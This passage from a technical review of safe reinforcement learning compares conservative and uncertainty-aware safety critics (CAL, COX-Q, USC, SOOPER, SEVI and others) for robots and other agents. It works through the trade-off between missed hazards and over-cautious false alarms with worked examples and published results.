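CAL also ran on a live advertising platform, where it chose bids for 47,244 advertisers and harm meant failing to meet an advertiser's target return. The policy stayed fixed for a week at a time, so an error in estimated harm could affect 51.2 million bids before the next update. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL missed the target in 18.2% and 17.3% of cases, a modest improvement over four other methods, which missed it in 19.5% to 23.1%. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method.

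The margin is least reliable when harm is rare. In one navigation task with sparse costs, Wu and colleagues found that even the upper estimate didn't overestimate early in training. Critics that have seen almost no harm can all predict low costs, and their agreement looks like confidence. How an engineer builds the ensemble affects how closely the critics agree, but no choice of k helps if they agree exactly.

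### Later methods based on confidence estimates

Pessimism can keep an agent from collecting the data that would correct it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called ORAC. ORAC trains its policy to limit the average cost of the worst outcomes, but while gathering data it subtracts the critics' disagreement from the predicted cost, which draws the agent towards actions whose cost is uncertain.

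McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze with a cost limit of 5. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, while the long path always costs 4. With a guard present 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, but its worst 5% of outcomes cost 20, so a cautious agent should take the long path. ORAC learned to do so in every run, and WCSAC, the method it extends, did in 60% of runs. When the chance of a guard was 10%, ORAC learned to take the long path in 80% of runs and WCSAC in 30%. McCarthy and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to an overestimated cost for the long path. They acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safety while it explores.

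Li and colleagues' 2026 method, COX-Q, limits this exploration by predicted cost and keeps CAL's adjustment to λ. Its critics predict a range of possible costs, and it makes them pessimistic by discarding the lowest predictions. Li and colleagues compared it with CAL and a version of ORAC in three simulated driving scenarios, with 2,000 test runs in each. The totals across the scenarios were:

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in tests | Tests that ran out of time |
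|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

CAL was the safest in training but had the most collisions afterwards, so fewer accidents during training don't imply a safer final policy. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so the small gap in collisions between ORAC and COX-Q may be chance. They also gave CAL one update per recorded step instead of its usual twenty, to keep it from becoming too cautious.

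COX-Q didn't solve the problem of rare harm either. In navigation tasks with sparse costs, its critics still underestimated costs early in training, and the policy exceeded its cost limit. Discarding low predictions slowed learning in these tasks, so Li and colleagues used a worst-case cost estimate instead. They also warn that their critics may agree too much on unfamiliar inputs because they learn from pooled predictions.

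### Which shifts each method can handle

CSC, MICE and CAL add danger in different places, so they respond differently to the three sources of distribution shift.

| Method | New surroundings | Changed dynamics | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | No direct effect in unrecorded states | No effect on familiar actions | Raises danger for new actions in recorded states |
| MICE | Helps if the hazards resemble remembered ones | Helps only after an accident | Helps if the policy approaches known hazards |
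| CAL | Helps if the critics disagree | No effect while old data keep the critics in agreement | Helps until the critics agree |

CSC is best suited to cases where the policy has changed. If the USB arm's new policy makes a fast push that isn't in the recorded data, CSC raises the push's danger score, even if the arm has never had an accident and all critics would rate the push as safe. But CSC's loss covers only recorded states. If someone moves the cables, the critic has to extrapolate to the new images, and the loss doesn't make it overestimate danger there. CAL may detect the new layout because its critics disagree, and MICE may recognise a collision with a cable if it has stored a similar collision.

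None of the three methods can account in advance for changed dynamics in familiar states. For example, a walking robot's feet may wear smooth, so that a turn it has made safely thousands of times now causes a fall. The turn is as common under the current policy as in the recorded data, so CSC adds nothing to its danger estimate. MICE has no similar fall stored, and CAL's critics agree because they learned from the same safe turns. After the first fall, MICE can adjust fastest, since it stores the new unsafe state and raises the estimated danger of similar ones. CSC and CAL adjust only once new falls outweigh the old data.

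The experiments mostly test a changing policy in an otherwise unchanged world, so the evidence for pessimism is strongest for policy-induced shift. The advertising trial took place in a live market, but it didn't measure how much the market changed. An engineer could combine the methods to cover more gaps, but the amounts they add to the danger estimate would accumulate and cause more false alarms.

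## Recognising and reducing over-caution

A critic that overestimates danger raises false alarms, and enough of them can stop a robot from doing its task. Even a low rate matters, because the filter checks every step. If the critic wrongly rejects 1% of harmless actions and these errors are independent, 70% of the USB arm's 120-step runs will contain at least one false alarm.

### How over-caution shows

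Accident counts can make over-caution look like success. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) tested a PID Lagrangian agent on two tasks in which a simulated car must press the correct button. The agent had no safety costs in ten runs of each task, but it never pressed the button. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) counts incomplete episodes separately from successes and failures, which makes such cases visible.

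A filter's interventions may also turn many different proposals into the same safe action, so the policy appears to explore while the robot keeps doing one thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging the difference between each proposed action and the executed one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three filters that each let through about 2% of hazardous actions. Each filter's input was camera images compressed by a different encoder. A planner steered a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, and the ball braked whenever the filter rejected an action.

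| Encoder | Safe actions refused | Episodes stalled | Goals reached | Block hazards passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for planning | 30% | 61% | 39% | 15% |
| Trained for planning and safety | 32% | 68% | 32% | 12% |
| Trained for safety alone | 16% | 22% | 72% | 3% |

In the maze runs, the third filter used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision.

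The first two filters were over-cautious and also missed more of the hazards the block caused, because their encoders had largely discarded the block's position. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. An engineer can run the same check on any critic by moving only the hazard and seeing whether the score changes.

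### Why high scores can hide the safer direction

Suppose a car can steer left, go straight or steer right, with true dangers of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. If a critic adds 0.20 to each of these, a threshold of 0.15 rejects all three actions, but left still has the lowest score. If it adds 0.95 and scores can't exceed 1, all three actions score 1, so the scores can no longer be used to pick the safest one.

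The differences shrink even before the scores reach the cap. Many networks keep their output between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, whose slope at a score Q is Q(1 − Q). The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same small change in the sigmoid's input moves the score about 25 times less at 0.99.

In constrained training, the policy follows the slope of predicted reward minus λ times the slope of predicted cost. When the cost surface is flat, its slope is zero, so raising λ has no effect and the policy gets no information about which direction is safer. When the surface is nearly flat, a large λ amplifies small errors in its slope. Nearly equal cost scores also strengthen the minimisation bias in a filter that picks the lowest-scoring action.

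Bethell and colleagues compared predicted and true costs across a map of CarGoal2, a task in which a car drives to a goal among 20 hazards. The error in the slopes of the predicted cost was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for CSC, the conservative critic described above. Yet CSC had the smallest error in the overall contrast between safe and hazardous areas. A critic can therefore distinguish safe areas from hazardous ones on average and still steer the policy badly.

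Large penalties for early failures can have the same effect on a reward critic. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to cross a small island without stepping into the water. After some early failures, it rated nearly every move as equally bad and moved back and forth between two or three squares until time ran out. When the agent was also given its distance from the water, it learned to reach the goal.

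Robots usually lack such a measurement, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict how many steps separate a state from harm, and give this prediction to the policy as an extra input. In a simulated driving task, this raised CPO's success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced its total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997. The prediction informs the policy about danger without a filter removing any of its choices. But it covers only a limited number of steps, so the start of a long one-way track towards a hazard can look safe.

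### The loop of refused actions

Learning theorists call the problem of one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, because you find out whether an apple is bad only if you bite it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) sets out the formal version, in which the learner sees an item's true label only if it accepts the item. A safety filter gives the critic the same one-sided feedback.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 low-risk actions that each cause damage 5% of the time, and 1,000 high-risk actions that each cause damage 30% of the time. In each round, it tries every permitted action ten times, then permanently refuses any action that has caused damage in more than 15% of its tries so far. On average, the errors develop as follows.

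| After round | High-risk actions still permitted | Low-risk actions refused | Low-risk actions above 15% if none were ever refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 86 | 86 |
| 2 | 65 | 90 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 95 | 16 |

If a low-risk action happens to cause damage in two of its first ten tries, its recorded damage rate is 20% and the robot never tries it again. If a high-risk action gets through the first round by chance, the robot tries it ten more times, which usually reveals the risk. The robot therefore corrects most missed hazards but accumulates false alarms, even though the rule applies the same limit to every action.

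Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying bad-looking options, but less often. In his example, an option's payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The final estimate averages −0.14. If the learner instead stops after a negative average, as a filter does, the same formula gives −0.24.

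A neural-network critic can sometimes correct a mistaken refusal without trying the refused action, because training on permitted actions also changes the scores of similar refused ones. This is less likely when the critic refuses a whole region and has no recent data nearby, especially if it raises its danger estimates where data are scarce.

Occasionally accepting a refused action at random would break the loop. *Apple Tasting* (2023) cites a bound by Helmbold and colleagues on the mistakes this involves. Suppose a learner that sees every label would wrongly accept at most M₊ items and wrongly reject at most M₋. With one-sided feedback over T decisions, a randomised learner can keep its expected mistakes to at most

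$$M_{+}+2\sqrt{T\,M_{-}}$$

With M₊ = 10, M₋ = 4 and T = 10,000, the limit rises from 14 mistakes to 410. Suppose the learner randomly accepts 2% of the items it would otherwise reject. It then takes about 50 false alarms to discover each of the four errors, or 200 in all, and up to 200 of the random acceptances may be bad. Accepting 200 bad apples may be tolerable, but a robot that accepts 200 unsafe actions could have 200 accidents.

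### The Uncertain Safety Critic

The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which Bethell and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2026, tries to correct exaggerated scores without trying the refused actions. It measures uncertainty by how sensitive the critic's parameters are to a sample:

$$u(s,a)=g^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top}+\delta I\Bigr)^{-1}g$$

Here g is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to its parameters, the sum covers the training batch, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the inverse defined. u is small if many samples in the batch depend on the same parameters in the same way.

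For example, suppose one parameter sets the score for gentle pushes and another sets it for fast ones. If the batch has 100 gentle pushes and one fast push, and δ = 0.1, then u is 1/100.1 ≈ 0.01 for a gentle push and 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 for the fast one.

USC then weights its pessimism by log(1 + u) and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The gentle push gets a weight of 0.01, and the fast push gets 0.65, or 1.29 if its predicted cost is above average. The pessimism therefore barely changes the scores of safe actions that are well covered in the data.

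The USC paper describes the pessimism as raising the scores of randomly drawn alternative actions. But minimising the loss as printed would lower those scores and raise the recorded action's score, so anyone rebuilding USC should check the released code.

Weighting alone would leave uncertain actions with high scores indefinitely. After each update, USC therefore picks the most uncertain samples in the batch and gives each a synthetic cost. This cost is an average over nearby samples that the critic predicts confidently, with closer samples counting for more. A penalty on large changes limits how far one update with these synthetic costs can move the critic.

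Bethell and colleagues tested USC on four car-driving tasks, a reaching task for a robot arm and a running task with a speed limit. They compared it with six other methods, including DDPG, a standard learning method with no safety mechanism. These are the results for CarButton1, where the cost limit was 5:

| Method | Training reward | Training cost | Success in ten test runs | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
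| DDPG | 6.20 | 9.50 | 90% | 71.4 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 50% | 0.0 |
| CSC | 5.48 | 5.57 | 70% | 7.9 |
| USC | 6.38 | 6.02 | 100% | 15.9 |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% fewer violations comes from this task, where training cost was 9.50 with DDPG and 6.02 with USC, a fall of 37%. The two other safety critics had slightly lower costs than USC. The second headline figure, an 83% lower error in cost gradients, comes from CarGoal2, where the error was 0.58 with the ordinary critic and 0.10 with USC.

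USC clearly reduced over-caution here, but it didn't keep the car within its cost limit. Its test costs also exceeded the limit in CarGoal2 and the harder button task. The synthetic samples seem to help with safety. Without them, USC still succeeded in every test run, but its training cost in the harder button task was 8.02 instead of 6.32. The method is also slow to train, taking 12 hours instead of 6 on the simplest driving task.

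### When interpolation misleads

Averaging neighbours works well if danger changes gradually, for example when the cost is the amount of excess force. It is risky near a sharp boundary. Take the car that needs 0.6 metres to stop, and suppose the uncertain sample is at 0.55 metres, where a crash is certain. Its confident neighbours are a crash at 0.50 metres and safe stops at 0.62 and 0.65. With weights in inverse proportion to distance, the synthetic danger is

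$$\frac{1/0.05}{1/0.05+1/0.07+1/0.10}\approx 0.45$$

If all the neighbours were safe stops just beyond 0.6 metres, the synthetic danger would be 0. This is more likely when accidents are rare, because the critic is confident mainly where it has many safe samples. Interpolation would then replace a useful overestimate with a missed hazard. If the same sample keeps receiving the same wrong target, the limit on each update delays this error but doesn't prevent it.

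The choice of distance also matters, because two camera images may be nearly identical even though a thin cable lies in the gripper's path in only one of them. Another problem is that USC's formula averages the neighbours' costs, while the critic predicts total future cost. If the averaged costs are for single steps, a state five steps before a crash can get a target of zero because nothing has gone wrong yet.

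An engineer could reduce these risks by interpolating only when all neighbours have similar outcomes, and leaving the score high otherwise. Bethell and colleagues found that interpolation helped on average, but their results don't include its error near hazard edges, where a mistake would matter most.

### Exploring with a known way back

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, collects real data about uncertain actions, but only while a known cautious policy can still keep the episode within its cost limit. This fallback policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data. At step t, the task policy's action passes if

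$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where c₍<t₎ is the discounted cost so far and d is the limit. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy for the rest of the episode. It includes a penalty for uncertainty in a learned model of the robot's dynamics. With d = 10, a cost so far of 4 and γᵗ = 0.9, an action with Q = 5 passes because the total is 8.5. One with Q = 7 brings the total to 10.3, so the fallback policy takes over.

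The task policy trains in the learned model, where it earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A simulated episode ends when the rule would switch to the fallback policy, and the task policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can do better itself.

Suppose two similar actions, A and B, each have a predicted cost of 1, but A has an uncertainty penalty of 3 and B has a penalty of 6. If the remaining budget is 5, the robot can try A but not B. Data from A may then reduce B's penalty to 3.5, which brings B within the budget. The robot can thus learn about a refused action before trying it, provided the model generalises correctly from A to B.

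The guarantee says that, with high probability, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode. It doesn't promise that the robot avoids each dangerous state. It requires:

- a fallback policy that meets the cost limit under every dynamics model consistent with the initial knowledge
- a learned model whose error bounds contain the true dynamics at every state and action, with high probability
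- smooth dynamics, rewards and costs with known limits on how fast they change, and independent Gaussian noise.

The second condition is the hardest to verify. In practice, Wendl and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and these networks can all agree on a wrong answer. Contact is a problem for the third condition, because a robot's motion can change abruptly when it touches something.

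SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy. It also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres. Over five runs, the car earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within its cost limit. In simulation, SOOPER used the fallback policy less often as training went on, which is good evidence that it was escaping the loop of refused actions. A hand-written fallback that only braked was also safe, but the agent learned more slowly with it.

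### What a false alarm costs

Cao and Bansal consider overconfidence more dangerous than over-caution, which is reasonable for a single decision if stopping is safe. But a filter may raise many false alarms for each accident it prevents. With its filter, the robot hand described earlier dropped 12 fewer objects but reached 44 fewer goals, so the filter was worthwhile only if a drop was worse than about 3.7 missed goals.

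Suppose harm costs H, an interruption costs F, the proposed action leads to harm with probability p, and the fallback policy leads to harm with probability q. Rejecting the action is then worthwhile if

$$(p-q)\,H>F$$

If an accident takes 600 minutes to repair and an interruption takes 3, it is worth rejecting any action with a danger above 0.005 when the fallback policy is perfectly safe. If the fallback policy fails 10% of the time, that threshold rises to 0.105.

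In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), every mistake in a task with a cart balancing a pole happened while the safety policy was in control, because the system had switched to it too late. The results also depended heavily on how well that policy had been trained. With one version, the system made no mistakes in three training runs, and with the worst version it made more than 25.

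Stopping was safe in Mootz and colleagues' maze because a ball at rest stays at rest. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall, a hovering drone drains its battery, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. In such cases q rises the longer the robot stalls, so a rejection that was sensible at first can become more dangerous than letting the robot move. The training data have to include what happens after a stop, because a critic trained only on episodes that end when the car comes to rest will learn that stopping is always safe.

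## Estimating the critic's uncertainty with ensembles, dropout and Bayesian methods

Suppose the USB arm's critic gives two pushes the same danger, 0.20. The record contains 1,000 tries of a gentle push, 200 of which did damage, but only five tries of a fast push, one of which did. For either push, nobody can predict whether the next try will do damage. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance in the outcomes, and more data won't reduce it. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the estimate of 0.20 itself. The estimate's standard error is 0.013 for the gentle push and 0.18 for the fast one, so the fast push's true danger could easily be 0.02 or 0.50. Another thousand tries of the fast push would remove most of this uncertainty.

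The two add up to the total variance of the cost C:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid\theta)\right]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\left(\mathbb{E}[C\mid\theta]\right)$$

Here θ ranges over critics that fit the record about equally well. The first term is the randomness each critic predicts in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second is how much the critics' predicted averages differ (epistemic uncertainty). When the outcome is binary, harm or no harm, the total depends only on the average score, so a critic that reports only the total doesn't show that its score is based on five tries.

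### Critics that predict a whole distribution

A *distributional critic* predicts how likely each total cost or reward is, instead of only the average. An engineer can then limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst outcomes. In ORAC's maze, the short path had a CVaR of 20, although its overall average was 4.7.

A critic that predicts a distribution over costs captures aleatoric uncertainty, but that distribution is still a single network's estimate. If the training data contains ten tries of a risky push and none caused damage, a distribution with all its probability on zero cost fits the data perfectly. For a push that nobody tried, the network extrapolates the whole distribution, just as an ordinary critic extrapolates a score.

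Errors can also grow in the tail. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the predicted distribution has a typical error of δ across all its percentiles, the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes can be wrong by up to δ/√ε, which is about 4.5δ for the worst 5%. The size of δ is unknown where there are no data.

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained several distributional critics for a small off-road car and pooled their predictions to capture both uncertainties. Suppose four of five critics predict no cost, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a crash that costs 10. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a crash, so its tail, the worst 10% of outcomes, has an average cost of 10. Calculating the tail average for each critic separately and then averaging the five results gives only 2. Stachowicz and Levine prove that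 pooling is always at least as pessimistic as averaging, and that the gap can't exceed the average difference between the critics' tails and the pooled tail.

### How each method estimates uncertainty

An *ensemble*, like the one in CAL, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the standard deviation of its critics' scores. The critics start from different random weights, and some engineers also train each one on a different random sample of the training data. Training makes the critics' scores similar where there are data, and engineers hope the scores will differ elsewhere.

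*Dropout* needs only one network. At each training step, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units, which keeps the network from relying too much on any one of them. To estimate uncertainty, the program also does this at run time, scoring the same action several times with different units switched off, then taking the average and standard deviation of the scores. The spread depends partly on how often units switch off, which the engineer chooses. For a model that multiplies its input x by a single weight w and sets the result to zero with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)w²x². Once w has settled, more data don't change this variance. A large network can learn to make its output less sensitive to dropout, but the spread isn't guaranteed to shrink in step with the amount of data.

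A *Bayesian network* replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Calculating that distribution exactly is impractical for a large network, so engineers approximate it. One method, Langevin dynamics, adds noise to ordinary training:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla U(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2T\eta}\;\xi_k$$

Here θ now stands for the network's weights, U is the training loss, η is the step size and ξ is random noise. At temperature T = 0, this is ordinary training, which settles on one set of weights. When T is positive, the noise keeps the weights moving. Under suitable conditions they visit each region in proportion to exp(−U/T), so they spend most of their time where the loss is low. An engineer can save the weights at intervals and treat the saved networks as an ensemble.

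Keswani and colleagues used noisy training for their reward critics, but when they tried it on their distributional cost critic, which predicts harm, it destabilised training, made the worst-case estimates inaccurate and led to violations. They went back to a standard optimiser for costs. Their finished system had the lowest cost in seven of ten simulated tasks, but its cost critic wasn't Bayesian, so this result isn't evidence for Bayesian safety critics.

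An *evidential critic* is a single network that outputs its own uncertainty. SEVI, Shithil and Liu's system for the USB arm, uses one.

1. Training converts each target from the backup into log-odds, so that it can take any value.
2. The network outputs four numbers. One is m, its best guess of the log-odds. The others are ν, which acts like a count of supporting observations, and α and β, which describe how noisy the targets are.
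3. The danger score is m converted back into a number between 0 and 1. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is that amount divided by ν.
4. The training loss rewards outputs that make the observed targets likely. It also penalises high values of ν and α when m is far from the target.

Suppose a gentle push and a fast push both score 0.10 and have α = 3. With ν = 10 and β = 1.82, the gentle push has an aleatoric variance of 0.91 and an epistemic variance of 0.09. With ν = 0.1 and β = 0.182, the fast push has an aleatoric variance of 0.09 and an epistemic variance of 0.91. Shithil and Liu's limit on epistemic variance for the USB task is 0.45, so their filter would pass the gentle push and reject the fast one.

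The weakness is that both sets of outputs assign the same likelihood to any given training target. The likelihood depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, which is 2.0 in both cases, so fitting the data determines the total variance but not how much of it comes from lack of data. That split depends on the penalty and the course of training. Training also adjusts ν only at recorded states and actions. Elsewhere the network extrapolates ν, so it can underestimate its uncertainty where it has no data.

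### Five predictions and three rules

Suppose five critics score three pushes and the threshold is 0.20.

| Push | Five scores | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, well recorded | 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fast, rarely tried | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Against a moved cable | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

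The rule that uses the mean accepts all three pushes. The other two rules reject the fast push because the critics' estimates for it differ. All three rules accept the push against the moved cable, which is a mistake if its true danger is 0.80.

The engineer can adjust caution by changing the multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.5, the fast push scores 0.21 and only just fails. The maximum has no such setting, and adding critics tends to raise the score, making the test stricter even though the robot has learned nothing new. If the critics' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the maximum is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two critics, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The maximum also lets one badly trained critic block an action.

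As a compromise, Ju and colleagues average only the most pessimistic critic scores for their four-legged robot. Averaging the worst two of five, for example, would give the fast push a score of 0.25. They also use the critics' standard deviation to adjust how strongly the filter corrects an action.

Taking the maximum score across critics separately for each action can exaggerate a policy's danger. Suppose one critic scores left at 0.10 and right at 0.50, and another gives the opposite scores. Both maxima are 0.50, but a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability has a danger of 0.30 under either critic. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by treating each critic's scores for all actions as one plausible set and evaluating a policy against a collection of such sets.

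### Why critics can agree and be wrong

The critics in an ensemble usually learn from the same data, so they share its gaps, as CAL's critics did when harm was rare. Training each critic on a different random sample doesn't help if the data contains no accidents, because no sample can contain one either. It also doesn't help on a slippery road if all the critics learned on dry ones.

Training critics on shared targets hides their disagreement. In the earlier example, the arm passes through s₀, s₁ and s₂ and then makes an unrecorded fast push at s₃. Suppose five critics score that push at 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. If each critic learns from its own next prediction, their scores at s₂ are these numbers times 0.95, so they still disagree there. If all five learn from the average, they all move towards 0.38 at s₂ and the disagreement disappears, although the true score is 0.76. Stachowicz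 and Levine's critics each use their own prediction, so their disagreement remains as a warning.

Similar networks tend to extrapolate in similar ways. If all five networks in an ensemble use the same frozen image encoder, and its output doesn't represent a thin cable, none of them can detect the cable.

Adding critics to an ensemble does little to reduce the errors they share. Suppose each critic's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9. With five critics, the average prediction has a typical error of 0.96, but the typical spread between the critics' predictions is only 0.28, so the spread understates the error by a factor of more than three. With a hundred critics, the error is 0.95 and the spread is 0.31.

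*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tested what disagreement between critics measures. It trains five cost critics with different starting weights, and each critic skips a random 20% of the samples at every update, but all five have the same targets. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.917. Some of this correlation is harmless, because good critics should all predict a higher cost for a cliff than for a flat floor.

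In one test, Hou and colleagues removed about a fifth of the states and actions from the training data, all from one region, and retrained the critics. They then measured how often the critics disagreed more about a state from the removed region than about one from outside it, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 75% when they removed states with large sensor readings, compared with 59% for critics trained on the same number of samples from all regions. When they chose the region another way, the figures were 67% and 57%. Adding noise to the comparison critics' targets didn't explain the difference. So disagreement responds to missing data, but far from reliably.

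Disagreement between the critics was much worse at finding wrong predictions. Over 223,607 steps from 15 trained policies, its correlation with the size of the critics' error was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. It picked out the worst tenth of predictions only 52% of the time on the same scale. When Hou and colleagues removed data and trained on complete recorded outcomes instead of shared bootstrapped targets, disagreement tracked the error better in one of their two tests but not in the other. These results are only partly consistent with the explanation that shared targets hide errors.

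### SEVI on two simulated tasks and a real robot

Shithil and Liu compared four critics: a plain one that outputs only a risk score, a dropout critic with ten passes, an ensemble of five, and their own evidential critic. They used the USB task and two simulated tasks. In the block task, a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall. In the nut task, the robot carries a square nut to a peg, and harm includes dropping or jamming the nut.

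They then gave the block task new camera angles and stack positions, and the nut task new positions for the nut and peg. The USB task used the changed scene described earlier. Each entry below gives the share of unsafe runs detected, followed by the share of safe runs with a false alarm.

| Task and conditions | Plain | Dropout | Ensemble | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, original | 77%, 7% | 74%, 10% | 86%, 5% | 92%, 6% |
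| Block, changed | 61%, 29% | 54%, 16% | 63%, 15% | 73%, 12% |
| Nut, original | 23%, 19% | 31%, 14% | 39%, 11% | 66%, 17% |
| Nut, changed | 38%, 41% | 55%, 46% | 34%, 15% | 48%, 17% |
| USB, original | 58%, 19% | 67%, 21% | 82%, 25% | 82%, 14% |
| USB, changed | 51%, 35% | 40%, 23% | 43%, 15% | 57%, 9% |

Shithil and Liu summarise each result as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs passed. In the changed USB scene, the ensemble raised it from 0.58 to 0.64 entirely through fewer false alarms, but detected only 43% of unsafe runs, compared with 51% for the plain critic. If safe and unsafe runs are equally common, the ensemble missed 8 more unsafe runs for every 20 false alarms it avoided. It was therefore the better choice only if missing an unsafe run is less than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is unlikely for a robot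 that can break a motherboard. The ensemble also detected fewer unsafe runs than the plain critic in the changed nut task.

The evidential critic had the highest balanced accuracy in every row, but it still detected only 57% of unsafe runs in the changed USB scene. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed this critic, so an independent one would be welcome. Recognising an unfamiliar scene is evidently much easier than working out which actions are dangerous in it. In the critic's internal features, the new scenes were more than 8.5 units from the training average, while ordinary runs averaged about 1.2.

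Shithil and Liu also measured *calibration*, or how well a critic's confidence matches its accuracy, on the USB task. If a critic is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the gap is 0.20. In the original scene, the average gap was 0.29 for dropout, 0.38 for the ensemble and 0.07 for the evidential critic. In the changed scene, the gaps were 0.13, 0.30 and 0.09. It would be odd for dropout to become better calibrated in unfamiliar conditions, so the mix of easy and hard cases may have differed between the two test sets. Comparisons within a scene are therefore safer than comparisons between scenes.

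All four critics were fast enough for the real robot arm, which acts every 100 milliseconds. Scoring an action took 2.4 milliseconds with the plain critic, 2.6 with the evidential one, 4.2 with dropout and 8.2 with the ensemble. The simulated block task allows 20 milliseconds per action, and the ensemble needed 7. However, the ensemble raised its alarms later, on average 37% of the way through a USB run instead of 26%, a delay of about 1.3 seconds.

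To check whether the evidential critic's uncertainty reflects missing data, Shithil and Liu recorded 200 runs in which the arm got stuck between two video ports. They trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of these runs and tested them on 50 others. Uncertainty fell steadily as the training data increased. This is encouraging, but a better fit could also reduce the total variance, and every critic had seen some examples of the situation.

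The most useful experiment used the evidential critic to filter actions during training. Over three training sessions of three hours each on the real arm, a filter that used only the critic's risk score allowed an average of 32 unsafe events, and the final policy succeeded in 66% of test runs. When the filter also rejected actions with high uncertainty, using the same fallback policy, it allowed 15 unsafe events and the success rate rose to 83%. Across all three tasks, using both signals reduced unsafe events by 23.5% compared with risk alone and by 31.1% compared with uncertainty alone. It makes sense that uncertainty alone performed worst, because that filter can allow an action that the critic is certain is dangerous.

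In the changed USB scene, false alarms fell from 36% with risk alone to 9% with both signals. Adding a second reason to reject actions can't reduce false alarms if the risk threshold and the critic stay the same, so the two versions must have used different thresholds or separately trained networks. Perhaps the uncertainty check allowed a laxer risk threshold, since the risk score no longer had to cover unfamiliar cases. If so, the benefit depends on setting the two thresholds together.

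Shithil and Liu didn't use the ensemble or the dropout critic to control the arm, so their results show that the evidential critic predicts unsafe runs better than an ensemble, but not that it would prevent more of them.

### The maximum of four critics

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) used the maximum rule in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* for agents that adapt to a new task from their recent history while their network weights stay fixed. Four critics predict the remaining cost of an episode, and the filter compares the highest prediction with the remaining cost budget. An action that fits the budget keeps its usual probability. An action that exceeds it by x has its weight multiplied by e⁻ˣ. For example, if the remaining budget is 2 and the predicted cost is 3, the weight falls to 37% of its original value.

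The tests used five simulated environments, some with hazards in places where training had rarely put them. In a grid world with invisible obstacles, the agent with the filter had an average return of 0.90 and a cost of 0.87, compared with 0.62 and 1.66 for the same kind of agent without it. A separate comparison in the grid world measured the extra critics' contribution.

| Version | Average return | Average cost |
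|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| One critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| Four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |

A single critic provided more than half of the improvement in both return and cost. Two critics had a higher cost than one, so a larger ensemble wasn't consistently safer.

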